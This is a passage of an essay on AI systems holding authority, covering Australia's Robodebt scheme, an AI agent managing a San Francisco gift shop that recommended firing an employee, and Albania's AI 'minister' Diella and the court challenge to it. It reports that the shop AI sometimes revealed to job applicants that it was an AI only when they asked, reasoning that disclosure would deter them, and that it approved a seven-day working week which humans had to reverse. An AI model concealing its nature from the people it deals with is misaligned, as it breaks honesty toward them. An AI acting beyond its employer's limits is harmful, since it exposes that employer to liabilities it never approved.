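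Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that it would be rare. He wrote that the expectation of human thought behind each decision was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because several government departments already used automated systems to make bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. He reasoned that an agency could not simply disown a dictated letter because the official who signed it had missed the typist's mistake, and he saw no difference when a computer had produced the text. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal.

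Like the rule of apparent authority, Kerr's approach protects people who reasonably rely on what an organisation tells them. The majority's approach lets the organisation disown a promise that its software sent but no official intended. People who know this have less reason to rely on anything the software sends them.

Read literally, the majority's test would also threaten the validity of automatic demands, since nobody in the department reached a conclusion about the shop worker's earnings before the program sent her a demand for A$5,850. But the majority accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every legal question, and a legislature can avoid the problem by stating in law that a program's decisions count as the agency's own. Kerr cited a 2011 Australian law on business names that does this. European judges considered a related question about automated credit scores in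 the SCHUFA judgment. The tax office could argue in court that a letter it regretted was not a decision, but many Robodebt recipients lacked the money or knowledge to contest the demands they received.

### The state remained responsible

In May 2020 the Commonwealth announced that it would refund all repayments on debts that relied on averaging. It later reduced the unpaid debts to zero. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme in June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

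The Commonwealth still contested the class action. It argued that some people had been overpaid, even if it had calculated their debts by an invalid method, and it denied that it owed recipients a duty of care. It did not blame the software in either argument, unlike Air Canada in a later case. On the first day of the trial, in November 2020, the Commonwealth agreed in principle to pay A$112 million without admitting liability.

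When Justice Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and two members of the class action used them to argue that officials had known the debts were unlawful or had not cared. In September 2025 the Commonwealth agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia approved this second settlement in June 2026. The two settlements total up to A$660.5 million on top of the refunds, which gives some idea of how much it can cost to withdraw a delegation late.

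Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on whether the officials deliberately or recklessly abused their powers. But Justice Beach, who approved the second settlement, thought that if they had, holding the Commonwealth liable would have been "smooth sailing". The officials were its employees doing their jobs under a scheme that ministers and Cabinet had approved, and the use of a program did not weaken the Commonwealth's responsibility.

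If the department had used an AI model instead of dividing by 26, the letters would still have come from the same department with the same powers to recover debts, so people would have had the same reasons to comply. A good model might have detected that the shop worker's earnings were seasonal and not flagged her for a debt. But if it had made a mistake, she would have found it harder to prove, because nobody can check a model's reasoning with payslips and a calculator, as they can with averaging.

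The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and open their algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that the welfare agency stop recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. This last change might matter most to the shop worker, because she could make her case to a person before the department took the money out of her next payment.

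## An AI as store manager: Andon Market in San Francisco

Since April 2026 an AI system called Luna has managed Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco with a few human employees. Andon Labs, which had earlier worked with Anthropic on Claudius's office shop, gave Luna the job and publicised the appointment. Unlike the Robodebt program, which made its demands in a government department's name, Luna has a title of its own, and its staff know that it is an AI. In August Andon Labs dismissed one of the employees on Luna's recommendation. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee.

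### What Andon Labs gave Luna

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs, signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an upscale district near the city's northern waterfront. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article in Spider's Web based on reporting by The New York Times. They gave Luna $100,000, equal to about 13 months' rent, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Spider's Web dates the opening to 10 April, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) dates it to 1 April.

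Luna runs the shop using a corporate card, a phone line, e-mail, internet access and the shop's security cameras. It chose the branding, stock, prices and opening hours, and it commissioned a muralist. The shelves don't show prices, so customers pick up a corded telephone and ask Luna what an item costs.

The AI could not unlock the door or stock the shelves, so it hired people. Petersson thinks this will be common. He told Time, as quoted in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), that AI systems could create a lot of economic value but would be "bottlenecked by physical labour".

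Luna set these workers' hours and gave them tasks over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also set their pay at $22 to $24 an hour, without health insurance. SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that Luna offered the women $2 an hour less than the man.

Andon Labs, however, is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", along with its qualification, "For now." *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the company's human team deals with personnel matters. If Luna cancels a shift, for example, people at Andon Labs sort out the worker's pay, so Luna cannot withhold those wages by itself.

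Luna does not own Andon Market, although the shop's website calls it San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique" and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Andon Labs holds the lease and put up the money. Luna is a manager only in a qualified sense, because its power varies with the decision. It could set the rota without asking anyone, which is delegated authority, but a dismissal needed human sign-off.

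Andon Labs set up a similar experiment in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona runs a café. To hire a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Fortune also reports that the café passed a labour inspection. Mona was less successful at ordering groceries. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

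### How Luna hired its staff

Luna advertised on Indeed, a job site, and interviewed applicants by phone. Luna offered some of them jobs after one call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because mentioning it would confuse candidates and put good ones off before they had read about the job. When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

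By its own account, Luna expected to lose applicants if it disclosed that it was an AI. It could hardly have hidden this from people once they started work, since the shop advertises its AI manager and customers phone it from the till. Enough people took the job for the shop to open, and at least one of the first employees was still there in August. Luna kept its authority over the people who stayed, even though they knew it was an AI, but anyone who disliked the idea of an AI boss could turn the job down. When an employer replaces an existing manager with an AI, the staff can avoid working under it only by resigning, and they may be less willing to accept an AI manager.

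### A lenient boss

The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and e-mailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It scheduled too few people for a busy weekend, then changed the plan after a discussion with the team. Mistakes in the rota also kept the shop closed for several days.

Luna was much stricter when writing rules than when dealing with employees. After the security cameras showed an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour, it updated the employee handbook. But TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder, reports that Andon Labs reviewed Luna's and Mona's conduct as managers and found that, between them, the two agents had approved all 26 requests for time off and given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

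Luna approved a seven-day working week, which humans had to reverse. In California, working seven days in a row can entitle an employee to extra pay, which Andon Labs would have owed. The company's agents also posted a salary publicly and sent staff messages at night. These actions look more careless than harsh, although the difference may not matter to the workers affected.

A manager who grants every request isn't exercising much authority. The agents may have done so because they treated a message from an employee much as a chatbot treats a message from a user, as something to help with. A worker who asked for Friday off was in effect giving an instruction, and the agent carried it out. One person who has worked under Andon Labs's agents said that she had to "boss the boss". The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports a more favorable view from employees and Andon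 Labs, that AI bosses are "kind, but sometimes dumb".

### The dismissal of August 2026

Luna wrote the employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had any basic rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning. Repeated lateness after a warning could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes the policy and quotes at length from the logs that Andon Labs published on 14 August.

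One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so their third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest. One Sunday, while working alone, they opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals and did not comment on the other 11.

This went on for so long because the policy applied only to unexcused lateness, and Luna kept excusing the employee. When the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna answered "no problem at all", told them not to rush, and added that the shop was always quiet between ten and eleven. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

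Luna had also forgotten the policy. According to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Andon Labs said that the handbook had somehow disappeared from Luna's memory. After the company's staff asked Luna to search its memory, it found the handbook, reviewed the case and proposed a documented verbal warning rather than immediate dismissal, because there was "no prior formal step on file". It offered to go further if the humans thought it was giving something too little weight.

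Andon Labs then told Luna that the employee had already had formal conversations and a written warning. Luna reviewed the record and recommended dismissing the employee, citing lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.

One of the ignored instructions was about snacks the employee had asked to buy with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway.

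A more serious refusal seems to have come after Andon Labs approved the dismissal but before anyone carried it out. The employee, alone in the shop, messaged that they were heading out to another store. Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave," explained that the shop could not be left open and unattended, and told the employee to come back if they had already left. The front-door camera then showed an empty shop with the door open. Luna reported this to the "Board" as a further reason for "the separation already greenlit".

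Barmann writes that Luna itself completed the termination and informed the employee. The other accounts agree that humans carried out the termination. Pirate Wires reports that Luna thought it best to break the news in a conversation and left that to a person, and NDTV says that Andon Labs's staff reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. Petersson said the company would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical. He thought it was neither, and that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner.

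Reports disagree about whether Luna had warned the employee before this. The Next Web says that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says that the employee had received a formal warning. But the logs show Luna repeatedly excusing late arrivals, and Luna found no formal step on file. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* says that an Andon Labs employee told Luna about the earlier warnings. The logs are the better evidence of what Luna knew, and they make it unlikely that Luna spent months deliberately escalating discipline. They do not establish who gave the warnings. Someone at Andon Labs may have, or Luna may have given them and forgotten.

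Sources differ on which model Luna runs on. The Next Web says that it is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Spider's Web said the same in May. Andon Labs's announcement, which NDTV reproduces, says that Luna "was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time". Both accounts can be right, because Petersson said in April that the company would switch to newer models as they appeared, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

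If so, the software managing the staff changed while the manager's name, Slack account and duties stayed the same, which broadly fits Weber's account of office. No report mentions a worker who objected or even noticed. But this hardly passes the test of succession, because the people who had set Luna up were still in charge.

### Whose decision was it?

Barmann thought that the humans had led Luna to its decision, which seems partly right. They chose the employee, raised the question, supplied the policy and came back with more information when Luna proposed a warning. Luna had more or less invited them to push. If an AI recommends whatever its superiors seem to want, its recommendation does little except let them attribute the decision to the AI.

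However, what they told Luna the second time was relevant, because the handbook allowed dismissal only after a warning. Luna first believed that no warning had been given and recommended one. After learning that there had been a warning, Luna recommended the next step. A conscientious personnel officer might well have done the same.

To test how much the decision depended on the model, Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. According to TechFeed, four of the seven recommended dismissal all three times, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did, and Andon Labs did not explain why. After someone on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not have fired the employee, the company tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs. Critics had often said GPT-4o agreed too readily with its users, which might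 explain the low rate, though the replays can't confirm this.

Three runs are very few. A model that recommends dismissal 20 per cent of the time, as GPT-4o did, would fail to recommend it in three runs out of three with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

So GPT-5.6 Terra could still recommend dismissal occasionally, despite its clean record. Likewise, a model with a 70 per cent chance of recommending dismissal in each run would do so in all three about a third of the time. The models' answers differed, which suggests that the facts did not force a single answer. But the replays don't show whether any of these models would have raised the matter unprompted, which Luna had failed to do for 17 late arrivals.

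Luna was even more lenient when hiring a replacement. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview, and in the replays the models did so in all 21 runs, treating a long list of short jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models how the last employee had behaved, they asked to check references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the candidate did not get the job.

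The reviewers therefore accepted the dismissal and blocked the appointment. Two decisions are too few to measure how much power Luna has, but in both, Luna changed its answer when the humans gave it new information, and in the second they also set a condition that overrode it. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a page on the start-up investor's website, describes the company's goal as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop", but Andon Market did not yet operate that way, at least in decisions about its staff.

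### What the workers obeyed

A worker who had been at the shop from the start spoke to Pirate Wires just after the dismissal became public. He called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal did not worry him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more concerned that Luna was not running the shop profitably. Another worker under Andon Labs's agents said he stayed because he needed a job.

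Neither man mentioned a duty to obey Luna. Andon Labs guaranteed their wages, and the work was not very demanding. This is close to Simon's employment contract. Opening the shop, serving customers and sending Luna a photograph of the shelves are tasks a shop worker would expect. Someone who thinks his manager is a non-entity can still do them every day without asking why.

The Stockholm baristas also kept making coffee while mocking Mona in front of customers with their Hall of Shame, a shelf of tinned tomatoes. The shelf is limited evidence, but it suggests that they did not see Mona's authority as very legitimate and that the café could run even so.

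Luna's position did have some effect on how staff behaved. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, visited the shop and tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then e-mailed back and forth with Luna about payment for about two weeks, and the two mugs they had ordered arrived broken. The employee showed standing obedience by keeping to what Luna had permitted even in its absence, though this did not help the customers. An employee who thought of Luna as a mere tool might have taken the cash and left a note.

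The rota is similar. When Luna made mistakes in it, the shop stayed closed, so the staff evidently relied on Luna to tell them when to work, and nobody had to persuade them to take a particular shift. But a rota also settles who gets a day off, so people have good reason to follow it even if they don't respect whoever wrote it.

The employee who lost the job twice disobeyed unwelcome orders. Luna's orders about buying the snacks and leaving the shop were both near the edge of the zone of acceptance or outside it. The model of disobedience would predict this, since Luna had never punished anyone. Luna could send a message in capital letters and watch through the camera as the employee walked out, but it needed humans to end the employment.

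A human shop manager also depends on an employer. She doesn't usually pay the wages herself, and she may need head office's approval to dismiss anyone. We don't conclude that she lacks authority just because her staff come in for the money. She can normally notice that someone is late, say so, and report it, and the staff know that head office will probably take her side. Luna had the same backing once Andon Labs took an interest, but the backing had no effect because Luna didn't notice problems and complain about them. Better memory and more initiative would fix much of that, and neither requires any change in the law or in how the staff feel about AI.

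The evidence suggests that people came to work because of the wages and the employer, but that Luna's position explains much of what they did there. The dismissal may have strengthened Luna's influence, because the remaining staff now know that Andon Labs will act on its recommendation, which makes its next warning more credible. The worker who spoke to Pirate Wires did not seem to see it that way, though he was not the employee who had been arriving late.

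The journalist Evan Ratliff tried a different arrangement at HurumoAI, a start-up he staffed with AI agents, one of which supervised a human intern. Shop staff know much of what to do without being told. They have to open the door at ten and serve customers at the till, whether or not Luna has sent any messages. An intern has fewer such cues and depends more on a supervisor to provide and judge work, so a forgetful AI supervisor would be a bigger problem. The AI would also have less to threaten the intern with, since internships are usually short and the intern expects to leave soon. If wages were most of what kept people at Andon Market, an AI would probably find it harder to hold authority over someone who had come mainly to learn.

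### An employer that can afford disobedience

Andon Market is an unusual workplace. Luna had hired only three employees before the dismissal, and the published evidence about how they felt is mostly a few remarks to reporters. They worked under cameras, for a company that recorded everything their manager wrote. They may have done some things for an audience, or out of curiosity about what the AI would tolerate.

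The shop also doesn't have to make money. Bloomberg reported an early loss of about $13,000, according to bzh.life. Time later reported that the bank balance had fallen by $38,814 in five months, from $100,000 in March to $61,186. These figures need not conflict, because they cover different periods and the fall in the balance includes money spent on stock and fittings. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. In September a reporter from SFGate found no customers there, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

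The shop has so little trade that an hour's delay on a Sunday costs almost nothing, so Andon Labs had little reason to make the employee obey Luna. It also gained something from the disobedience, because it studies how AI agents fail. An employee who was late 17 times while Luna said "no problem" gave it a finding, a blog post and a great deal of press coverage. A shopkeeper who depended on the shop's income would either have dealt with the employee much earlier or replaced Luna.

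The company's promise to its staff has a similar effect. It guaranteed their pay and human review of any dismissal, so the workers risked little by accepting Luna as a manager and not much more by ignoring it. An ordinary business that put an AI in charge to save money might offer neither protection. Its staff would have stronger reasons both to do what the AI told them and to resent it, and we can't tell from Andon Market which reasons would prove stronger. Petersson worries about the first possibility. According to Barmann, he told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that letting such models fire workers may lead to a future that humans don't want to live in.

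## An AI as government minister: Diella in Albania

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that his new government would include Diella, an AI system that would take over decisions on public tenders. News outlets around the world reported that Albania had appointed an AI minister. However, the presidential decrees behind Diella's title gave responsibilities only to Rama. In October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to those decrees, partly because it found no sign in them that Diella was a minister. Luna's title at Andon Market was much less grand, but it came with a few real powers, such as setting the rota.

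### From help desk to cabinet

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", began as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians get official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), a state body, built Diella with Microsoft. Diella uses OpenAI's language models, which AKSHI accesses through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. AKSHI designed the workflows and scripts that guide how Diella responds to requests.

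The first version, launched on 19 January 2025, was a text chatbot that directed people to the right service. AKSHI later added a voice and an animated woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. The actress Anila Bisha provided the face and voice under an agreement that ran until December 2025.

When someone asked Diella for a certificate, it worked out which service they needed, and e-Albania's existing software produced the document. According to a government web page reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carry its digital seal. People normally take a seal to mean that an authority vouches for the document. Here that authority was still the Albanian state, and Diella had not decided whether anyone was entitled to anything.

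Rama's plan for tenders would have required Diella to make decisions of that kind. According to Dawn (2025), he said that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders and that the tenders would be "100-percent corruption-free". The government intended to transfer the work in stages.

When a town puts a road repair out to tender, officials publish the requirements, firms submit bids, and the officials check the bids and choose one. A corrupt official can write the requirements to suit a friend, disqualify a rival over a missing form or mark the friend's bid generously. Software that checked every bid the same way could remove some of these opportunities. But to run the tender, it would need the power to turn a firm down, which a help-desk chatbot does not have.

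The government's web page lists Diella as "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". The text that JavaNews reproduces describes the minister's mission as making public services more accessible, digitising state documents and processes, and bringing AI into the country's most important sectors, but it does not mention tenders.

### What the decrees gave the prime minister

Albania's president, Bajram Begaj, signed two decrees that mention Diella. Decree 331, of 12 September, appointed Rama as prime minister. Its second article also made him responsible for "the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'", in the English wording of Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Decree 333, of 15 September, appointed the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet, and repeated the provision.

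Both decrees make Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and keeping it running. That responsibility does not in itself make Diella a member of the government. Neither provision states what Diella may decide, who must follow its decisions or how anyone could appeal against them.

The second decree, by contrast, assigned named human ministers to specific posts, such as Pirro Vengu to the defence ministry. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* notes that Diella was not on the list and attributes the omission to the provision in the earlier decree.

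The president's office was also careful when journalists asked about the legal basis. Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reports its reply that the article assigned the prime minister a specific function, which the winning party had proposed, and that Begaj had so far issued a decree only for the prime minister. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that when Begaj was asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did not describe Diella's role as a ministerial post.

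The public heard little of this caution. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that the decrees created a virtual ministry led by an AI minister. The German broadcaster DW described Diella as "officially a Cabinet minister" and then noted that Diella was missing from the 16-member cabinet Begaj had approved. The reporters' confusion is understandable, since the decrees use the word "minister" and the government's website gives Diella the full title.

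Legal-rational authority depends on rules that create an office and set its limits. The decrees contain no such rules for Diella. At most, they allow Rama to build a system that someone might later delegate decisions to, if the law on tenders permits such delegation.

### Twenty-five minutes in parliament

On 18 September Rama showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar gave a speech. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he gave up his own speaking time for it, arguing that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. Diella therefore did not need its own right to address parliament.

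In the speech, the avatar said that being called unconstitutional had hurt it. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes its reply that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The avatar also told members of parliament that it had come to help people, not to replace them. A week earlier, Rama had announced a much larger role for Diella, proposing that it make all decisions on tenders.

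Opposition members protested throughout the session. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the parliamentary group of the main opposition Democratic Party, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy". The session was supposed to include a debate on the new cabinet and its programme, but it ended after 25 minutes. Eighty-two members of Rama's Socialist Party voted in favour, and the opposition did not vote. The political analyst Andi Bushati called the session unprecedented because the government and opposition had not held their customary debate.

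Before the vote, CP24 reported that it was unclear whether Rama would ask members to vote on Diella's position. Diella was not on the list of ministers, so a vote for the cabinet approved Diella only indirectly, if at all.

Rama continued his theatrical presentation of Diella in October, when he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for members of parliament. Such an assistant takes instructions from the member it serves, so deploying all 83 would not increase the number of people who had to obey Diella.

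### What Diella has decided

There is little public evidence that Diella has decided anything since then. The published accounts of the court case, which run to November 2026, do not mention a contract Diella awarded, a bidder it rejected or an official who had to carry out its instructions. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the court described Diella as an instrument for processing data faster and more efficiently in public tenders, with the aim of preventing unlawful acts. This description does not establish how many tenders Diella has handled or whether its output changed the result of any.

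Nobody is known to have received an order from Diella, whereas Luna's employee received one that they could ignore. The opposition members who shouted during Diella's speech were not disobeying Diella, because the speech contained no instructions to them, and Rama could not have dismissed them from parliament for shouting.

Diella could have had influence despite the missing evidence. If officials used it to check the paperwork for a road contract without telling anyone outside the office, it could affect who won. A losing firm would see only an official's signature on the rejection letter, so it would have no reason to mention Diella in an appeal.

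### Who controls the scripts

Rama's promise of incorruptible tenders rested on the idea that software cannot take bribes or reward friends, but the people who configure it can. In January 2026, *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) alleged that Diella had been a smokescreen for an embezzlement scheme. Bardhi had already called it a façade for government theft. These are accusations by a journalist and a political opponent, not court findings. The Constitutional Court case concerned the decrees and did not test these accusations.

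The accusations do draw attention to AKSHI's position, because someone corrupt there could exclude a firm without altering the AI model. Suppose three firms bid for the road repair, and the system excludes any firm that has not completed a state contract worth at least €500,000. If one firm's largest completed state contract was worth €480,000, someone at AKSHI could have chosen the threshold to exclude that firm. An official who reads the system's report would see only that the firm failed a requirement.

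Moving decisions from procurement officials to Diella would therefore give more power to the people who write its scripts. They would be fewer than the officials in town halls and ministries, which might make them easier to supervise, but a single corrupt person could then influence tenders all over the country. A record of every change to the scripts would help, as long as people outside AKSHI could read it. Microsoft and OpenAI also have some control, because a new version of the model might assess the same documents differently.

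If officials obeyed Diella's output without question, they would be following criteria that AKSHI's staff had chosen. The prime minister would be responsible for those criteria and could tell AKSHI to change them, so it would be hard to describe the officials as obeying an AI.

### Why the deputies lost

Thirty-nine Democratic Party deputies asked the Constitutional Court to repeal the two provisions. They argued that Begaj had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister a responsibility not found in the constitution or the law. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reports their view that only parliament could create a structure of ministerial rank. They also argued that Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister.

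On 27 November 2025 the court sent the case to a plenary session. According to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court considered the documents on 26 May 2026 and rejected the request by a majority on 8 October. It published its reasons on 9 November.

The court found no legal basis for hearing the case. Under Article 131 of the constitution, it can review normative acts, which lay down general rules. A decree requiring every town to score bids with an AI system would be an example. The provisions about Diella concerned one person, the newly appointed prime minister, and according to the court they did not by themselves create any new powers or structures, so it could not review them as normative acts.

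The court can also settle disputes between state institutions about their powers. The deputies had argued that the president had interfered with the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament. The court accepted that this might be a dispute about powers, but held that a fifth of the deputies could not bring it as a group, because they had not identified any power of their own that the president had infringed. The institutions whose powers were supposedly at stake had little reason to complain, since Rama led the cabinet and had asked for Diella, and his party had the votes in parliament to approve his government.

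The remaining claim was that Diella was not eligible to be a minister. Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së* reports that the court found no specific constitutional office-holder whose eligibility it could examine, whatever terms the decrees used. The decrees did not appoint Diella to the Council of Ministers or to any other constitutional body.

The Albanian news agency ATSH published the longest quotations from the judgment in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court described the virtual minister as an AI program that has no legal capacity, cannot act independently and has no rights of its own. The rules on who may become a minister, and on which other jobs a minister may hold, therefore do not apply to it. Diella is also not a ministry, because it lacks a ministry's organisation,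 property and legal responsibility.

The deputies' best argument, that a program obviously can't be a minister, worked against them. The court's majority more or less agreed, and therefore saw no minister whose appointment it could review. The deputies might have had a better case if the president had listed Diella beside the defence minister, because the court would then have had an appointment to review.

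### A ruling that each side could quote

The court concluded that there were no grounds to examine the merits of the case, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). The ruling therefore did not confirm that Diella's appointment was constitutional, as the Bosnian broadcaster ATV noted when the court announced it in October.

TV Klan (2026), an Albanian broadcaster, reported instead that Diella's appointment and operation remained in force. The provisions did survive, so Rama is still responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. But the court had found no appointment of Diella to a constitutional office, so no such appointment could remain in force. A viewer who heard only that the opposition had lost could easily conclude that the judges had accepted Diella as a minister.

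### What a tool cannot do to a public power

The court noted that it had never considered AI before, and also made some general remarks about it. It said that public powers come from the constitution and the law, and belong to the bodies and officials to whom the law assigns them. It wrote that using a technological tool cannot "create, extend, transfer or replace" such a power.

If the law allows an official to award road contracts worth up to €100,000, using Diella does not raise that limit or let her award hospital contracts. The decision remains hers rather than AKSHI's, and Diella's score for a bid does not replace it. If she chooses the wrong firm, she or her office must answer for it, and she cannot use the software as an excuse. In the Robodebt and Air Canada cases, too, the organisation remained responsible for what its software had told people.

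According to Radio Nacional, the court added that public bodies need a clear and foreseeable legal framework for AI, especially where its results may affect people's rights or obligations. They must ensure human and institutional oversight, protect personal data, guard against discrimination and algorithmic bias, and be able to suspend a system if its data may have been manipulated or compromised. The last requirement would matter a good deal if anyone at AKSHI did tamper with the scripts.

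These remarks contradict Rama's announcement. If responsibility and power stay with the official, Diella cannot take "all decisions" on tenders in any legal sense. It can still make recommendations for the official to approve. The published accounts of the reasons do not explain how closely she must examine a recommendation before signing it, so her approval could still be a formality.

It is uncertain how much weight the remarks will carry. The court did not need them to reject the request, so a later court might depart from them. But they are the court's first statement on the subject, and a firm that lost a tender because of an AI system's score would quote them.

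### The judges who disagreed

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the merits and struck down the provisions. They also thought an AI system cannot perform the constitutional function of a minister, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. The avatar had told parliament that the constitution does not mention flesh or blood. The dissenters' reasoning implies that it does not need to, because nobody can vote a program out of office or take it to court.

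The majority would probably not have disputed much of that, since it also denied that Diella held a minister's powers. The two sides disagreed over the word "minister". The majority held that the wording of the decrees changed nothing. According to 24 Ore, the dissenters argued that presenting Diella as a minister was not merely a political choice or a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the state administration and the cabinet are organised.

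A third judge agreed with the result but not with the majority's reasoning. He thought the result could rest on the provisions being individual rather than general. In his view, the deputies had never asked the court to settle a dispute about powers or to rule on anyone's eligibility. He held that a court may choose which law applies to a request but may not change the request itself. He warned that doing so could limit access to the court, because someone who later brought one of those claims properly might be told that the court had already decided it.

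### Was the title empty?

On the majority's account, the decrees gave Diella no legal powers, the list of ministers did not include it, and it addressed parliament only because Rama let it use his speaking time. Since no tender is publicly known to have depended on its output, the simplest explanation is that Rama gave a chatbot a title because doing so attracted attention and made him look serious about corruption, an important issue in Albania's negotiations to join the European Union.

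But people can obey something that has no legal power over them, as many did when they received Robodebt's demands. Suppose Diella ranks one road-building firm first, and the official who must award the contract prefers another. The official has the legal right to choose. However, the prime minister has said publicly that Diella's decisions will be free of corruption, so if the official departs from its ranking, people may suspect that she has taken a bribe. If she follows it and the road turns out badly, she can say that she did what the AI minister recommended. She might sign even if she thought the ranking was wrong, and after a year or two she might stop forming her own opinion. Diella's rankings would then have something like a minister's standing, although no law had given it to them.

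Most of the pressure on her would come from Rama, though, rather than from the title. She would have similar reasons to follow a program called "tender-checking software" if the prime minister had promised that it was incorruptible and he could harm her career. People were afraid of the Robodebt program even though it had no title and they didn't need to think of it as an official. The title might even work against Diella. Many Albanians, including some with no loyalty to the opposition, have criticised it as useless and a waste of money, and an official may find it easier to overrule a minister people laugh at than dull software that nobody has heard of.

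The dissenters' worry about the word "minister" is still reasonable. If a procurement office told a firm by letter that the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence had decided against it, the firm might well believe that the minister had the power to do so. A better-informed firm would quote the Constitutional Court and ask which official had made the decision. Smaller firms without lawyers would be more likely to accept the letter, as many welfare recipients accepted Centrelink's letters.

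For now, the view that Diella's title is empty has better support. The other view depends on officials and bidders deferring to Diella, and no published case shows them doing so. Procurement offices' records of how they treat Diella's recommendations could change that assessment.

Diella's position also depends heavily on Rama. The majority read the decrees as addressed to him individually, as the prime minister Begaj had just appointed. If so, responsibility for a virtual minister presumably doesn't pass automatically to the next prime minister. AKSHI would still have the software, but a new prime minister who didn't want Diella in the government could ask the president to leave that sentence out of the decree.

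## Laws that reserve offices and dismissals for human beings

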